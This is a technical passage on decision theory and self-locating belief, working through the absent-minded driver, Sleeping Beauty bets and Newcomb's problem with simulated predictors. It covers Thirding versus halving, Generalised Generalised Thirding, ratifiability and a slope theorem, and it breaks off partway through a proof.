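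Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there was ever a paradox. On their account, a driver at one junction can determine only what happens at that junction. The driver knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other junction, but cannot control the choice made there. The driver should therefore take the behaviour at the other junction as given and choose the best act at the current one, which is the one-shot calculation. The driver can coordinate the two choices only while still at the bar.

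In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as a reasonable way to read the problem, but not the only one. Aumann and his co-authors had said that controlling a later choice from the current junction would take some mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what equally mysterious process convinces a driver that a change of mind is a single event, with no bearing on what the same driver will do in identical circumstances. The question is fair if the driver is trying to predict their choice at the next junction. It has less force against the calculation of what the present act would cause.

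Piccione and Rubinstein also propose a test. Suppose a program tells the driver how to randomise at each junction, and the driver can press a key to replace it, from then on, with a program that continues with a different probability. They think a rational driver with a rational program should never want to press the key. But suppose the original program continues with probability 2/3 and the replacement with probability 1/3. Pressing the key is then worth 1 at the first junction and 3 at the second. A driver who expects never to press it values pressing it at 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 3 = 1.8, which is more than the 1.6 from leaving the program alone.

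The key changes the problem, so this result does not show that the ex ante policy fails. A replacement made at the first junction is still running at the second, so it works as a memory, which the original problem excluded. When planning at the bar, a driver with this program and this key does best to press it with probability 1/4, which gives an expected utility of 1.375, compared with 1.333 for never pressing. Never pressing is therefore a mistake, as the calculation at the junction showed.

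Itzhak Gilboa defended the one-shot reading by treating the driver's problem as a game between two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game has an extra equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. That equilibrium yields 2 on average, more than a single forgetful driver can get from any policy. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the one-shot reading to games with several players. They regard it as one extreme, suitable when a player can control only the immediate act, and recommend other methods for players who can plan ahead.

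### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

Drivers who treat their choice as applying at both junctions go wrong only if they also use Thirding. Tewolde and colleagues define an evidential calculation in which the agent supposes that a change of policy applies at every past and future visit to its present situation, while its policy in distinguishable situations stays the same. This is closer to conditioning on a policy than to conditioning on a single act. A driver who already knows the policy would learn nothing about the other junction by conditioning on a single act.

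We can combine this with double halving. The driver is certain to reach at least one junction, so being at one does not change the probability of any history. The value of choosing q is 4q − 3q², the same as in the bar, so the driver chooses q = 2/3.

The remaining combination is causal theory with double halving. The driver gives the first junction a probability of 1 − p/2, because the histories that include both junctions have a total probability of p and half of that goes to each. Continuing once is then better by

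(1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) − (p/2) × 3 = 4 − 6.5p + 1.5p²,

which is zero when p is about 0.74.

| The choice applies to | Beliefs | Probability of continuing | Worth, from the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| This junction (causal) | Thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| This junction (causal) | Double halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| This and any later junction | Thirding | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Every junction (evidential) | Double halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |

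Thirding works with causal decision theory because it counts a history once for each visit to the situation, and causal theory evaluates a change of action at one visit at a time. Double halving works with evidential decision theory because it counts each history once, and evidential theory evaluates a change at all of the history's visits together. A mismatched pairing gives repeated situations too little or too much weight.

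The same pattern appears when Beauty bets. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet, in a problem with the structure of Sleeping Beauty, that pays $1.10 after heads and loses $1 at each waking after tails. A second bet, invented for this report, loses $3 after heads and pays $1 at each waking after tails. Beauty gets the same offer at every waking. Judged on Sunday, both bets are bad, since the first loses 45 cents on average and the second 50 cents.

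| Beauty on waking | Value of the first bet | Value of the second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Causal halfer | +$0.05 | −$1.00 |
| Evidential thirder | −$0.97 | +$0.33 |
| Evidential halfer | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |

The causal halfer accepts the first bet because it looks fair for a single waking, and loses $2 whenever the coin lands tails. The evidential thirder accepts the second bet because they count the two wakings after tails once in the probabilities and again in the payoffs. Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that causal theorists should therefore be thirders and evidential theorists halfers.

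Tewolde and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) with showing that one of the two good pairings is stricter than the other. Every policy that is best ex ante passes the evidential test with double halving, and every policy that passes that test also passes the causal test with Thirding. But some policies pass the causal test and fail the evidential one, and some pass the evidential test without being best ex ante.

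In a variation on the driver's problem, somebody at each junction offers the driver a utility of 1.5 to end the journey there, and refusing means continuing with probability 2/3 as before. A causal thirder who expects to refuse every time values refusing at 1.6, and so refuses. But judged from the bar, always refusing is worth only 4/3, while always accepting is worth 1.5. Always accepting also passes the causal test, because a driver who expects to accept is certain to be at the first junction, where refusing once is worth only 1. The causal test therefore approves both policies, whereas the evidential halfer compares 4/3 with 1.5 and accepts.

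*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) raises a separate problem for evidential theory. In a variant of Sleeping Beauty, an evidential Beauty accepts each of a set of bets that together are sure to lose (a Dutch book), whether she is a halfer or a thirder. The argument works only if her act is evidence of what she would do at wakings where she has different information. The definition that Tewolde and colleagues use excludes such evidence, so the Dutch book does not apply to it. But an evidential theorist may find the exclusion hard to justify, because if Beauty's choice is evidence about what she does in an identical room, it is presumably also evidence about what she does in a room that differs only in the colour of its door.

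### Whether good advice supports a belief rule

In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer studies games in which the payoffs from separate wakings add up. In these games, causal thirders keep to the plan with the highest ex ante payoff, and halfers sometimes do not. Conitzer warns against inferring from this that Thirding is correct.

One reason for caution is that the advice depends on both a belief rule and a decision theory. A convinced causal theorist can treat the driver case as evidence for thirding, while a convinced evidential theorist can treat it as evidence for halving. Someone unsure about both the belief rule and the decision theory learns only that causal decision theory works badly with halving and evidential decision theory works badly with thirding.

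Thirding also gives expected values that differ from the ex ante ones, even when it leads to the same choice. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that the driver values the journey at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 on reaching a junction, although reaching one was certain. Under double halving, the value stays at 4/3. For reasons unrelated to the quality of the resulting decisions, an agent may prefer halving to keep its expectations the same when nothing surprising happens, or Thirding to make its probabilities match long-run frequencies.

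Piccione and Rubinstein think that committing to the ex ante optimum is obviously the right rule of behaviour, but they do not conclude that an agent's beliefs must support it. They suggest that the mistake might be to maximise expected utility at the junction at all. Leonard Savage's classical theory assigns probabilities to states that do not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what the driver did at the first.

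The agreement between plan and act also depends on the assumption that the agent's situations divide into separate groups, and that the agent always knows which group it is in and nothing more. Board drops this assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the one-shot test.

A more recent argument for Thirding does not rely on expected winnings. Abramowitz thinks the literature on Beauty's bets wrongly treats money as utility. If Beauty can stake any share of her wealth at even odds, she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything on tails, both before she sleeps and each time she wakes. This multiplies her wealth by eight if the coin lands tails but leaves her with nothing if it lands heads, so over many repetitions she is certain to go broke.

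Abramowitz has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. Suppose that she stakes a fraction b on tails at each waking. Her wealth is multiplied by 1 − b after heads and by (1 + b)² after tails, so from Sunday's point of view she should maximise

½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b).

A thirder who considers one waking at a time maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b). This is two-thirds of the earlier expression, so both are greatest at b = 1/3. A halfer who considers one waking at a time weights the two logarithms equally, and so stakes nothing.

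Abramowitz also proves that no Dutch book can trap a thirder who accepts only bets that increase this growth rate, and gives a Dutch book that traps a halfer. Apart from small adjustments, the bet before sleep doubles Beauty's wealth after tails and cuts it by a third after heads. The bet at each waking increases her wealth by half after heads and cuts it by a third after tails. The halfer accepts both. After tails she takes the waking bet twice and ends with 2 × ⅔ × ⅔ = 8/9 of her starting wealth. After heads she roughly breaks even. The small adjustments make the waking bet just acceptable and turn the result after heads into a loss.

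The criticism of expected winnings is sound, but it does not affect the averaged formula, which uses utilities. Growth-rate betting is the special case in which utility is the logarithm of wealth. The argument also does not refute every halfer. The halfer in Abramowitz's argument evaluates each waking separately, as a causal theorist would. An evidential halfer counts both wakings after tails and so maximises the same expression as on Sunday. She also stakes a third of her wealth, and she rejects the waking bet in the Dutch book because she calculates that it would multiply her wealth by a geometric mean of √(3/2 × ⅔ × ⅔), or about 0.82.

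## Dependants that are not exact copies

Sleeping Beauty and the absent-minded driver know who they are, and are unsure only which awakening or intersection this is. To use the same averaging in Newcomb's problem, an agent must also think that it might be the predictor, or something the predictor is running. Changing the forecast is worth $1,000,000 and one-boxing at the real boxes costs $1,000, so a causal decision theorist should take one box if the chance that its act determines the forecast is above 1 in 1,001. But it is hard to justify assigning any chance at all to this. If the predictor or twin matches the agent only imperfectly, the agent must also work out what its act would amount to in that other role.

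### Being the one in the simulation

Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), thinks the only plausible way to predict such a choice almost perfectly is to measure the person's brain in great detail and simulate their deliberation on a very powerful computer. Neal is a functionalist about consciousness, meaning he thinks a process that works like a mind is a mind, whatever it runs on. On this view, the simulated person would be conscious and would experience sitting in front of two boxes. Someone making the choice therefore cannot tell whether they are the simulated person or the participant in the room.

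Neal had written up the idea twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. Scott Aaronson reached it independently in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). The predictor cannot easily remove the uncertainty. Treutlein points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (2017) that a simulation able to recognise itself as one would no longer serve its purpose.

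In the 2026 paper, Neal works through the numbers. If the predictor runs one simulation and the participant thinks each role equally likely, one-boxing is better by

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

With a perfect simulation, a policy of always one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than a policy of always two-boxing. This is exactly twice the one-shot figure, which is the value of changing only one of the two decisions, the simulated one or the real one. An agent reasoning about a one-shot change affects either the forecast or the boxes in front of it, but never both. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with approaches such as functional decision theory, in which a single choice determines both.

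The argument works only if the simulated person cares what the real one receives. A simulation that cared only about itself would expect the predictor to switch it off whatever it chose. It would then decide as if it were the real participant, because if it were the simulation, its choice would make no difference to anything it cared about. Under causal decision theory it should therefore take both boxes, as usual. Neal finds this indifference bizarre in someone who thinks almost exactly as the participant does and can never be sure they aren't the participant.

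Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a person perfectly, because copying a quantum state disturbs it. But a program on an ordinary computer is easy to copy, and a predictor could forecast its choice by running the copy in the same artificial surroundings. Neal leaves open whether the right choice for such a program is also the right choice for a person, partly because two identical runs might amount to two conscious beings or only one.

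### Two models of one predictor

A predictor who is right 75% of the time fits this story less well. Neal finds it hard to imagine that a simulation could fool the person inside it and still give such poor forecasts. He suggests that the simulation might be excellent and that a careless assistant might introduce the errors later, when filling the boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the predictor might simulate the agent only some of the time. Both explanations can reproduce the 75% predictor exactly.

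| | Simulates half the time | Always runs one noisy simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Tosses a coin. After tails, simulates the agent and forecasts the same act; after heads, forecasts at random | Simulates the agent, then forecasts the same act with probability 0.75 and the other act with probability 0.25 |
| Expected number of decisions by the agent | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chance of being the simulation | 1/3 | 1/2 |
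| Gain from one-boxing in the simulation | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss from one-boxing at the real boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average lead of one-boxing | $332,667 | $249,500 |
| Lead × number of decisions | $499,000 | $499,000 |

The chances in the table come from Generalised Thirding, which counts expected visits. In the first model there is always one real decision and, half the time, a simulated one, so the simulation accounts for 0.5 of an expected 1.5 decisions, or ⅓. The average lead is ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000. In the second model, one-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%, an expected gain of 500,000, so the average lead is ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 1,000.

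The chance of being simulated and the lead both differ between the two models, although records of the predictor's forecasts would look identical. The product in the last row is the same in both models because it equals the ex ante difference between the two policies, which depends only on the forecasts.

In the first model, a halfer would put the chance of being the simulation at 1/4, lower than the thirder's figure, but one-boxing would still have the higher expected payoff, by $249,250. The halfer and thirder rules agree whenever the number of simulations is fixed. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* finds that both give a 2/3 chance of being simulated in a version with two simulations. It also argues that even a small chance of being simulated should persuade a causal theorist to leave the thousand dollars when the million is visible.

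### Three ways to replace a twin with simulations

Both models of the predictor turn a problem with an imperfect dependant into one that contains only copies of the agent. Piccione and Rubinstein's result then applies, so no one-shot change looks better than following the policy that is best ex ante. Cooper and colleagues ask which other dependants can be treated this way, and give three methods that place different conditions on the dependence function.

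**Exact simulation.** Suppose a dependant draws N independent acts from the agent's policy, then uses a rule, g, to turn the list of N acts into probabilities for its own act. Its dependence function is the average of g over the possible lists, weighted by each list's probability. Those weights are products of action probabilities, so the function is a polynomial in the action probabilities. Its coefficients come from the probabilities g assigns, so they cannot be negative. Cooper and colleagues prove the converse, so simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly if and only if it can be written as a polynomial with non-negative coefficients.

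Theodora passes this test in the first version of Dorothea's problem. Her dependence function there, 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, has a negative coefficient as it stands, but one can rewrite it using both p and 1 − p:

F(p) = 5/6 × [p³ + 3p²(1 − p)] + 1/6 × [3p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)³].

The first bracket is the probability that at least two of three simulated Dorotheas cooperate, and the second is the probability that at least two defect. So Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority did and with probability 1/6 did the opposite.

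Over her two awakenings, that makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Dorothea therefore gives herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. A simulated Dorothea changes the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Changing the majority raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening by 4/6, and this is worth 3 to Dorothea if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening. The lead of cooperating over defecting is

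6/7 × 3 × F(p) × (4/3)p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

Seven times this is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, the slope of the ex ante utility 2 − 2p + 3F(p)². The lead is zero when p is about 0.88. That is the best policy ex ante, worth about 2.19, compared with 2.08 for either pure policy. If Dorothea always cooperates, the other two simulations never disagree, so no single simulation can change the result, and defecting leads by 2/7.

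Neal finds the same effect in Newcomb's problem when the predictor follows the majority of three simulations. The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but Neal thinks it refutes a common view of the problem, that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always make the same choice.

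With two actions, a non-constant polynomial does not work if it equals 0 or 1 at some mixed policy. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent cooperates. This is 0 if the agent always defects and 1 if the agent tosses a fair coin. Since the dependant never cooperates with an agent that always defects, it must defect whenever all its simulations defect. But if the agent tosses a coin, N simulations all defect with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the dependant cannot cooperate with probability 1.

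**Simulation in the limit.** The second version of Dorothea's problem needs another method. A drug given to Dorothea while she decides makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and otherwise has no effect. If she would cooperate with probability p when undrugged, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks that Theodora will cooperate at both awakenings with the same overall probability, so the probability at each awakening is

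F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

A square root is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of simulations can reproduce it. But Theodora could run N simulations and apply F to the share that cooperate. If three out of four cooperated, for example, she would cooperate with probability F(0.75). As N grows, her behaviour approaches F everywhere. Cooper and colleagues show that such an approximation exists exactly when F is continuous, and that the best ex ante policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original.

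In this version, always cooperating is best ex ante. The expected utility is 2.1 + 0.8p, because Dorothea's own cooperation reduces her utility by 2, Theodora's increases it by 3, and each cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. With N simulations at each awakening, cooperating is better by roughly 0.8/(2N + 1), which is positive for large N but shrinks towards zero as N grows. Dorothea's chance of being herself also shrinks, and is 1 in 201 with 100 simulations at each awakening. A better approximation therefore requires her to be more confident that she is not in her own cell.

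Another weakness of the method is that its results can depend on which approximations the analyst chooses. The best ex ante policy is always a limit of policies that pass the one-shot test, but an odd choice can make other policies limits as well. Cooper and colleagues describe approximations that get ever closer to F while wiggling ever more rapidly, and each wiggle can create a new policy that passes.

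**Local simulation.** A one-shot change departs only slightly from an existing policy, so the model of the dependant only has to be accurate for policies close to that one. In the third method, the number of simulations and the rule g may therefore depend on the agent's policy, as long as they give the right value and slope of F at that policy. This is possible exactly when F is differentiable there.

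If Dorothea always cooperates, one simulation at each awakening is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulated Dorothea cooperates and 0.527 if she defects. These numbers match the value and slope of the square root at p = 1. They are wrong further from p = 1, since they imply that Theodora would cooperate with a committed defector 52.7% of the time, whereas F gives 31.6%. The error doesn't affect a one-shot calculation, but it would affect a comparison of whole policies.

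Since the simulations vary with the policy, Dorothea must suppose that her policy affects which simulations Theodora runs, but that her act does not. She could assume less under the first method, because the same account of Theodora fitted every policy.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Once only the height and slope of F matter, the simulations themselves are dispensable. Cooper and colleagues remove them in a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It describes each dependant j by two things, both of which may vary with the agent's policy:

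- a weight, ρⱼ, which is zero or more and says how strongly the dependant's policy responds to the agent's;
- a transformation function, τⱼ, which gives the dependant's action probabilities when the agent, supposing itself to be that dependant, takes action a.

They must satisfy one equation. If the agent's policy moves a small fraction ε of the way from π₀ to another policy π′, then, ignoring terms that vanish faster than ε,

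Fⱼ(π₀ + ε(π′ − π₀)) = Fⱼ(π₀) + ε × ρⱼ × [Σₐ π′(a) × τⱼ(a) − Fⱼ(π₀)].

As the agent's policy moves towards always taking action a, the dependant's policy moves towards τⱼ(a) at ρⱼ times the rate. Suitable weights ρⱼ and transformation functions τⱼ exist whenever F is differentiable.

The agent's probability for being in a state is then the expected number of visits to it, multiplied by the weight of whoever acts there, and divided by the total of these products over all states. Call that total W. The value of an act is

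E[u | do(a), π₀] = Σₛ P(s | π₀) × Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, τ(a)) × V(s′),

where τ belongs to the dependant acting in s. This is the earlier formula with one alteration: the act passes through τ before it takes effect. An exact copy has a weight of 1 and τ(a) = a, which gives back ordinary Generalised Thirding. The dependence function cannot do τ's job, because applying F directly to single acts can rule out the policy that is best ex ante.

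The rule works because of what happens to ex ante utility when the agent's policy moves slightly towards action a. Each dependant's policy moves by ε × ρ × [τ(a) − F]. To first order, the effect on expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits multiplied by the value of that change on one visit. Dividing by W turns the sum into the agent's weighted average, so

slope of ex ante utility towards a = W × (value of taking a − value of not deviating).

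With two actions, subtracting one slope from the other gives a check. One action's advantage over the other, multiplied by W, must equal the ordinary slope of ex ante utility with respect to p.

The weights are not unique. Any simulation model with N simulations gives a valid weight of N, and fractional weights are allowed too. A smaller weight requires acts with more extreme effects, and below a minimum, τ would need negative probabilities. For the 75% predictor and an agent that always takes one box, the minimum is 2/3. With that weight, the agent has a 2/5 chance of being at the forecast, where one-boxing fills the box with probability 0.75 and two-boxing never does. One-boxing's lead is 0.4 × 750,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = $299,400. Multiplied by W, which is 5/3, this is again $499,000.

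### Dorothea on medication

We can calculate the value of a one-shot change in the second version of Dorothea's problem, assuming that she always cooperates when undrugged. The drugged Dorothea cooperates with probability 0.9. The continuation value is therefore 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2 in DoC, where Theodora has cooperated twice, and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in DoD, where she has not. Theodora cooperates with probability √0.9 (about 0.949) at each awakening.

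For the drugged Dorothea, a weight of 1 works, with a transformation function that mixes the chosen act with a fair coin:

τ(a) = 0.8a + 0.2 × (½ cooperate, ½ defect).

Choosing to cooperate thus means cooperating with probability 0.9, and choosing to defect means cooperating with probability 0.1. For Theodora, Cooper and colleagues use a weight of 2. At this policy, her transformation function makes her cooperate with probability 0.9/√0.9 (about 0.949) if Dorothea chooses to cooperate, and 0.7/√0.9 (about 0.738) if Dorothea chooses to defect.

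Dorothea acts once, with weight 1, and Theodora acts twice, with weight 2 each time, so W is 5.

| State | Chance of being there | Cooperating compared with defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Theodora, first awakening | 0.400 | +0.600 |
| Theodora, second awakening, having cooperated | 0.379 | +0.632 |
| Theodora, second awakening, having defected | 0.021 | 0 |
| Dorothea | 0.200 | −1.600 |

In Theodora's states, choosing to cooperate raises her chance of cooperating by 0.211. At the second awakening after a first cooperation, that is worth 3 × 0.211 = 0.632. At the first it is worth slightly less, because Theodora might still defect at the second. In her own cell, Dorothea loses only 1.6 by choosing to cooperate, not 2, because the drug sometimes overrides her. The weighted average is

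0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.16.

Cooperating does better, so she has no reason to depart from her policy. The slope of 2.1 + 0.8p is 5 × 0.16 = 0.8.

The published version of this example gives the drugged Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and τ(a) = a. The lead is then 1/6 and W is 4.8, so the slope is still 0.8. However, these choices do not satisfy the defining equation. If π′ is the policy she already has, nothing should change, but the right-hand side becomes 0.9 + ε × 0.8 × (1 − 0.9). The smallest valid weight at this policy is 8/9. The error does not change the verdict because it affects the values of both acts equally.

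A weight of 0.8 would be correct in an enlarged problem with a separate state in which the drug takes over and Dorothea decides nothing. Similarly, in the model where the predictor simulates half the time, the chance of 1/3 comes from ordinary Thirding with the coin toss as a separate event, not from giving the original predictor a weight of 0.5.

Other valid weights for Theodora lead to the same advice with different beliefs.

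| Theodora's weight at each awakening | Dorothea's chance of being herself | Lead of cooperating | Lead × total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one local simulation) | 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 100 (simulation in the limit) | 1/201 | 0.004 | About 0.8 |

### Whether a prediction is someone the agent could be

A causal decision theorist may see no problem here. On this view, taking both boxes is right, and an agent's wish that it had committed to something else beforehand does not show that it has misjudged who it is. Cooper and colleagues are looking for beliefs that would justify the ex ante best policy, so someone who does not think acts have to conform to that policy does not need those beliefs.

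The other objection is that a prediction is usually not a person. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that the argument depends on prediction requiring a complete emulation. Neal's 2006 paper replies that anyone who takes the near-perfect predictor seriously should at least suggest how else it could work. This is a reasonable answer if the predictor is nearly perfect, but not if it is only 75% accurate.

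Neal describes a predictor who does not need a simulation. A town's inhabitants are of Norwegian or Italian descent, and the two groups tend to approach Newcomb's problem differently. They also differ in religion, reading and diet, so the predictor might reach 80% accuracy using church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores. A membership list does not deliberate, so a participant who is deliberating knows that they are not part of the predictor's process. Neal recommends taking both boxes here, and taking one box only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. He adds that anyone who thinks a simulation would have no inner life should treat it like the membership list.

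Neal's functionalism therefore supports little beyond the argument for detailed simulations. Cooper and colleagues need a broader criterion, and tentatively suggest that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the agent believes that a prediction will always match its own act, it could then treat the prediction as an exact copy, whether or not anything in the predictor resembles a mind. This avoids having to settle what is conscious. But matching in a single output is a much weaker similarity than matching in a whole process of thought, and an imperfect predictor does not guarantee even a matching output. The weights and transformation functions let the agent calculate with partial similarity, but they do not show that partial similarity is a reason for the agent to think it might be the other thing.

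Formal results do not establish that a forecast of an agent's behaviour is one of the agent's decision points. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves that a globally best policy is always consistent with causal decision theory and Thirding-style probabilities, though other policies can be too. This result applies once an agent has granted that it might be at any of several decision points.

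Ordinary evidence can also count against the identification. Suppose Dorothea wears red shoes and Theodora wears blue ones. Dorothea can look down and see that she is not Theodora, and under most theories of self-locating belief she should then assign zero probability to being Theodora. Cooper and colleagues deliberately let her keep the probability above zero, partly because causal theory could otherwise fail to support the ex ante best policy. A causal theorist will reply that this is a reason to want the belief but is not evidence that it is true.

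The calculation uses Dorothea's utility to value Theodora's acts, although the real Theodora wants a short sentence for herself. This makes sense if Theodora simulates Dorothea, because the simulated Dorothea would have Dorothea's aims. Without any simulations, Dorothea has to imagine being her twin while still caring about her own sentence.

Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem shows how far the method can reach. The predictor studies a sample of other people to find out whether most of the population are one-boxers or two-boxers. It fills everyone's box if most are one-boxers and no one's if most are two-boxers. Within any one population, two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers, so the usual argument that one-boxers end up richer does not apply. But an agent who regards itself as typical will take its own policy as evidence about the majority, so its dependence function will slope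 upwards. Generalised Generalised Thirding then gives the agent some chance of being the forecast and, unless the slope is very slight, recommends taking one box. The agent can accept this as causal advice only if it thinks it might itself be the result of the predictor's survey of other people.

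## From single changes to a choice of policy

The value of a one-shot change always presupposes an existing policy, so an agent with no policy cannot use it to choose one. But the agent can test a policy it is considering by supposing that it already has that policy, computing the value of each action on that supposition, and checking whether it would rather do something else. If it would not, the policy is ratifiable.

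### The test

Cooper and colleagues define a policy π₀ as ratifiable if

E[u | do(π₀), π₀] = maxₐ E[u | do(a), π₀].

The left side is the value of acting as the policy prescribes on this occasion, and the right side is the value of the best single action. Because the left side is an average of the actions' values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, it can equal the right side only if every action the policy uses is as good as the best one. A policy of cooperating nine times in ten therefore passes only if cooperating and defecting are equally good for an agent who has that policy. An action the policy never uses can be worse than the ones it uses, but not better.

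The policy affects these values by determining how the dependants act, how the agent itself will act later, and how likely the agent is to be in each state. An action that is best under one policy may be worst under another, so the agent has to propose a policy and then check it, much as one checks a proposed equilibrium in a game. It cannot rank the actions first and build a policy from the best ones.

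In a case from Gibbard and Harper, a man knows that Death will look for him at midnight in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death is good at predicting where he will be. Suppose that the man stays in Damascus with probability p, that Death independently goes there with the same probability, and that survival is worth 1 and dying 0. Staying is then worth 1 − p and leaving is worth p. If he is sure to choose one, the other is better. The two are worth the same only when p = 1/2, so only that policy is ratifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that this solution assumes Death cannot predict the result of the coin toss the man uses to decide.

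### From Jeffrey to Joyce

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, as an addition to evidential decision theory. He distinguished an act from the decision to perform it, and called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act has the highest expected utility under the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box still expects $1,000 more from taking both, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable.

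Ratifiability thus allowed an evidential theorist to recommend two-boxing. According to the encyclopedia entry, Jeffrey later conceded that it does not make the evidential and causal theories agree in every case, and Joyce argued that the motivation for it is causal anyway. In the mid-1980s Paul Weirich and William Harper brought the test into causal theory. They asked whether an option has the highest causal expected utility given that the agent takes it. This avoids evaluating a decision by the merits of the act it selects, which can differ from the merits of the decision itself. For example, driving through a flooded stretch of road may be the quickest way home, but deciding to do so may be unwise if the water could be deep enough to swamp the car.

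Brian Skyrms and Ellery Eells studied how an agent might arrive at a ratifiable choice. The agent starts with some probability of taking each act, computes the acts' expected utilities, uses them to revise the probabilities, and repeats. If the process settles, the final probabilities describe a mixed policy. The man in Damascus, for example, might settle on a probability of 1/2 for each city.

This work became more important after Andy Egan published a set of apparent counterexamples to causal decision theory in 2007. In one of them, an assassin is deciding whether to shoot, and knows that shooting would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that hitting the target is worth 1 to him, missing is worth −3 and not shooting is worth 0. He misses if he has the lesion and hits otherwise, and an assassin who shoots with probability p has the lesion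 with probability p. Shooting is then worth

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−3) = 1 − 4p.

Shooting looks good to him if he is sure that he will not shoot, and terrible if he is sure that he will. The only ratifiable policy is to shoot with probability 1/4.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her own decisions, and that standard evidential theory violates this principle while standard causal theory does not. Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan's alleged counterexamples make agents commit themselves before using all the available information about what their acts would cause. On both accounts, deliberation in cases like Egan's ends in a probability for each act. The agent must still perform one act, and may regret it. Arntzenius counts this regret against the act, whereas Joyce does not.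 Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an act.

The test that Cooper and colleagues use does not settle this dispute. If the assassin is certain that he is the assassin, his policy of shooting with probability 1/4 passes the test, but the test does not determine whether he would have anything to regret after shooting.

### The slope theorem

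Which policies an agent can ratify also depends on its self-locating beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain the boxes are real can ratify only two-boxing. An agent that follows Generalised Generalised Thirding gives some probability to being the forecast, so it can ratify only one-boxing. Cooper and colleagues prove exactly which policies can be ratified under Generalised Generalised Thirding.

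Their theorem concerns small shifts of policy. Write U(π₀) for the ex ante expected utility of π₀, and suppose that the agent moves a fraction ε of the way from π₀ towards always taking action a. The slope towards a is

[U(π₀ + ε(a − π₀)) − U(π₀)] / ε

as ε shrinks to zero. If the dependence function is differentiable and the agent's beliefs follow Generalised Generalised Thirding, then π₀ is ratifiable exactly when no action has a positive slope. In other words, no small shift towards any action raises ex ante utility to first order. A shift might still raise it by an amount proportional to ε², and the test would not detect this.

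This extends Piccione and Rubinstein's result for exact copies, a case for which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) had already found the exact condition. Tewolde and colleagues identify this condition with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. The absent-minded driver's policy of continuing with probability 2/3 satisfies them, for example. The condition doesn't involve the weights or the transformation functions, so the same policies are approved whichever valid weights and functions are chosen.

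The theorem follows from the identity behind Generalised Generalised Thirding:

slope towards a = W × (E[u | do(a), π₀] − E[u | do(π₀), π₀]).

Here W is again the total of expected visits times weights. If W is positive, an action has a positive slope exactly when it is better than not deviating. If W is zero, nobody who gets to act responds to small changes in the agent's policy. All the slopes are then zero and the policy passes. (The proof assumes that a dependant with zero weight keeps its existing policy whatever the agent does, which the main definition does not state.)

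### Proof of the identity

A policy shift can change what happens at every decision, while a one-shot change affects only one. The proof shows that the effect of a small policy shift is the sum of the effects of the single changes.

Suppose that every dependant's policy moves a fraction ε of the way from its existing policy π to another policy π′. We can produce the same behaviour by tossing a biased coin before each decision. With probability ε the coin lands heads and the dependant draws its action from π′; otherwise it draws from π. In a control version, the same coins are tossed but everyone ignores them and always draws from π. The effect of the shift is the difference in expected utility between the two versions, which we can split up by the number of heads before play ends.

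1. **No deviations.** Everyone draws from π in both versions, so these cases contribute no difference.

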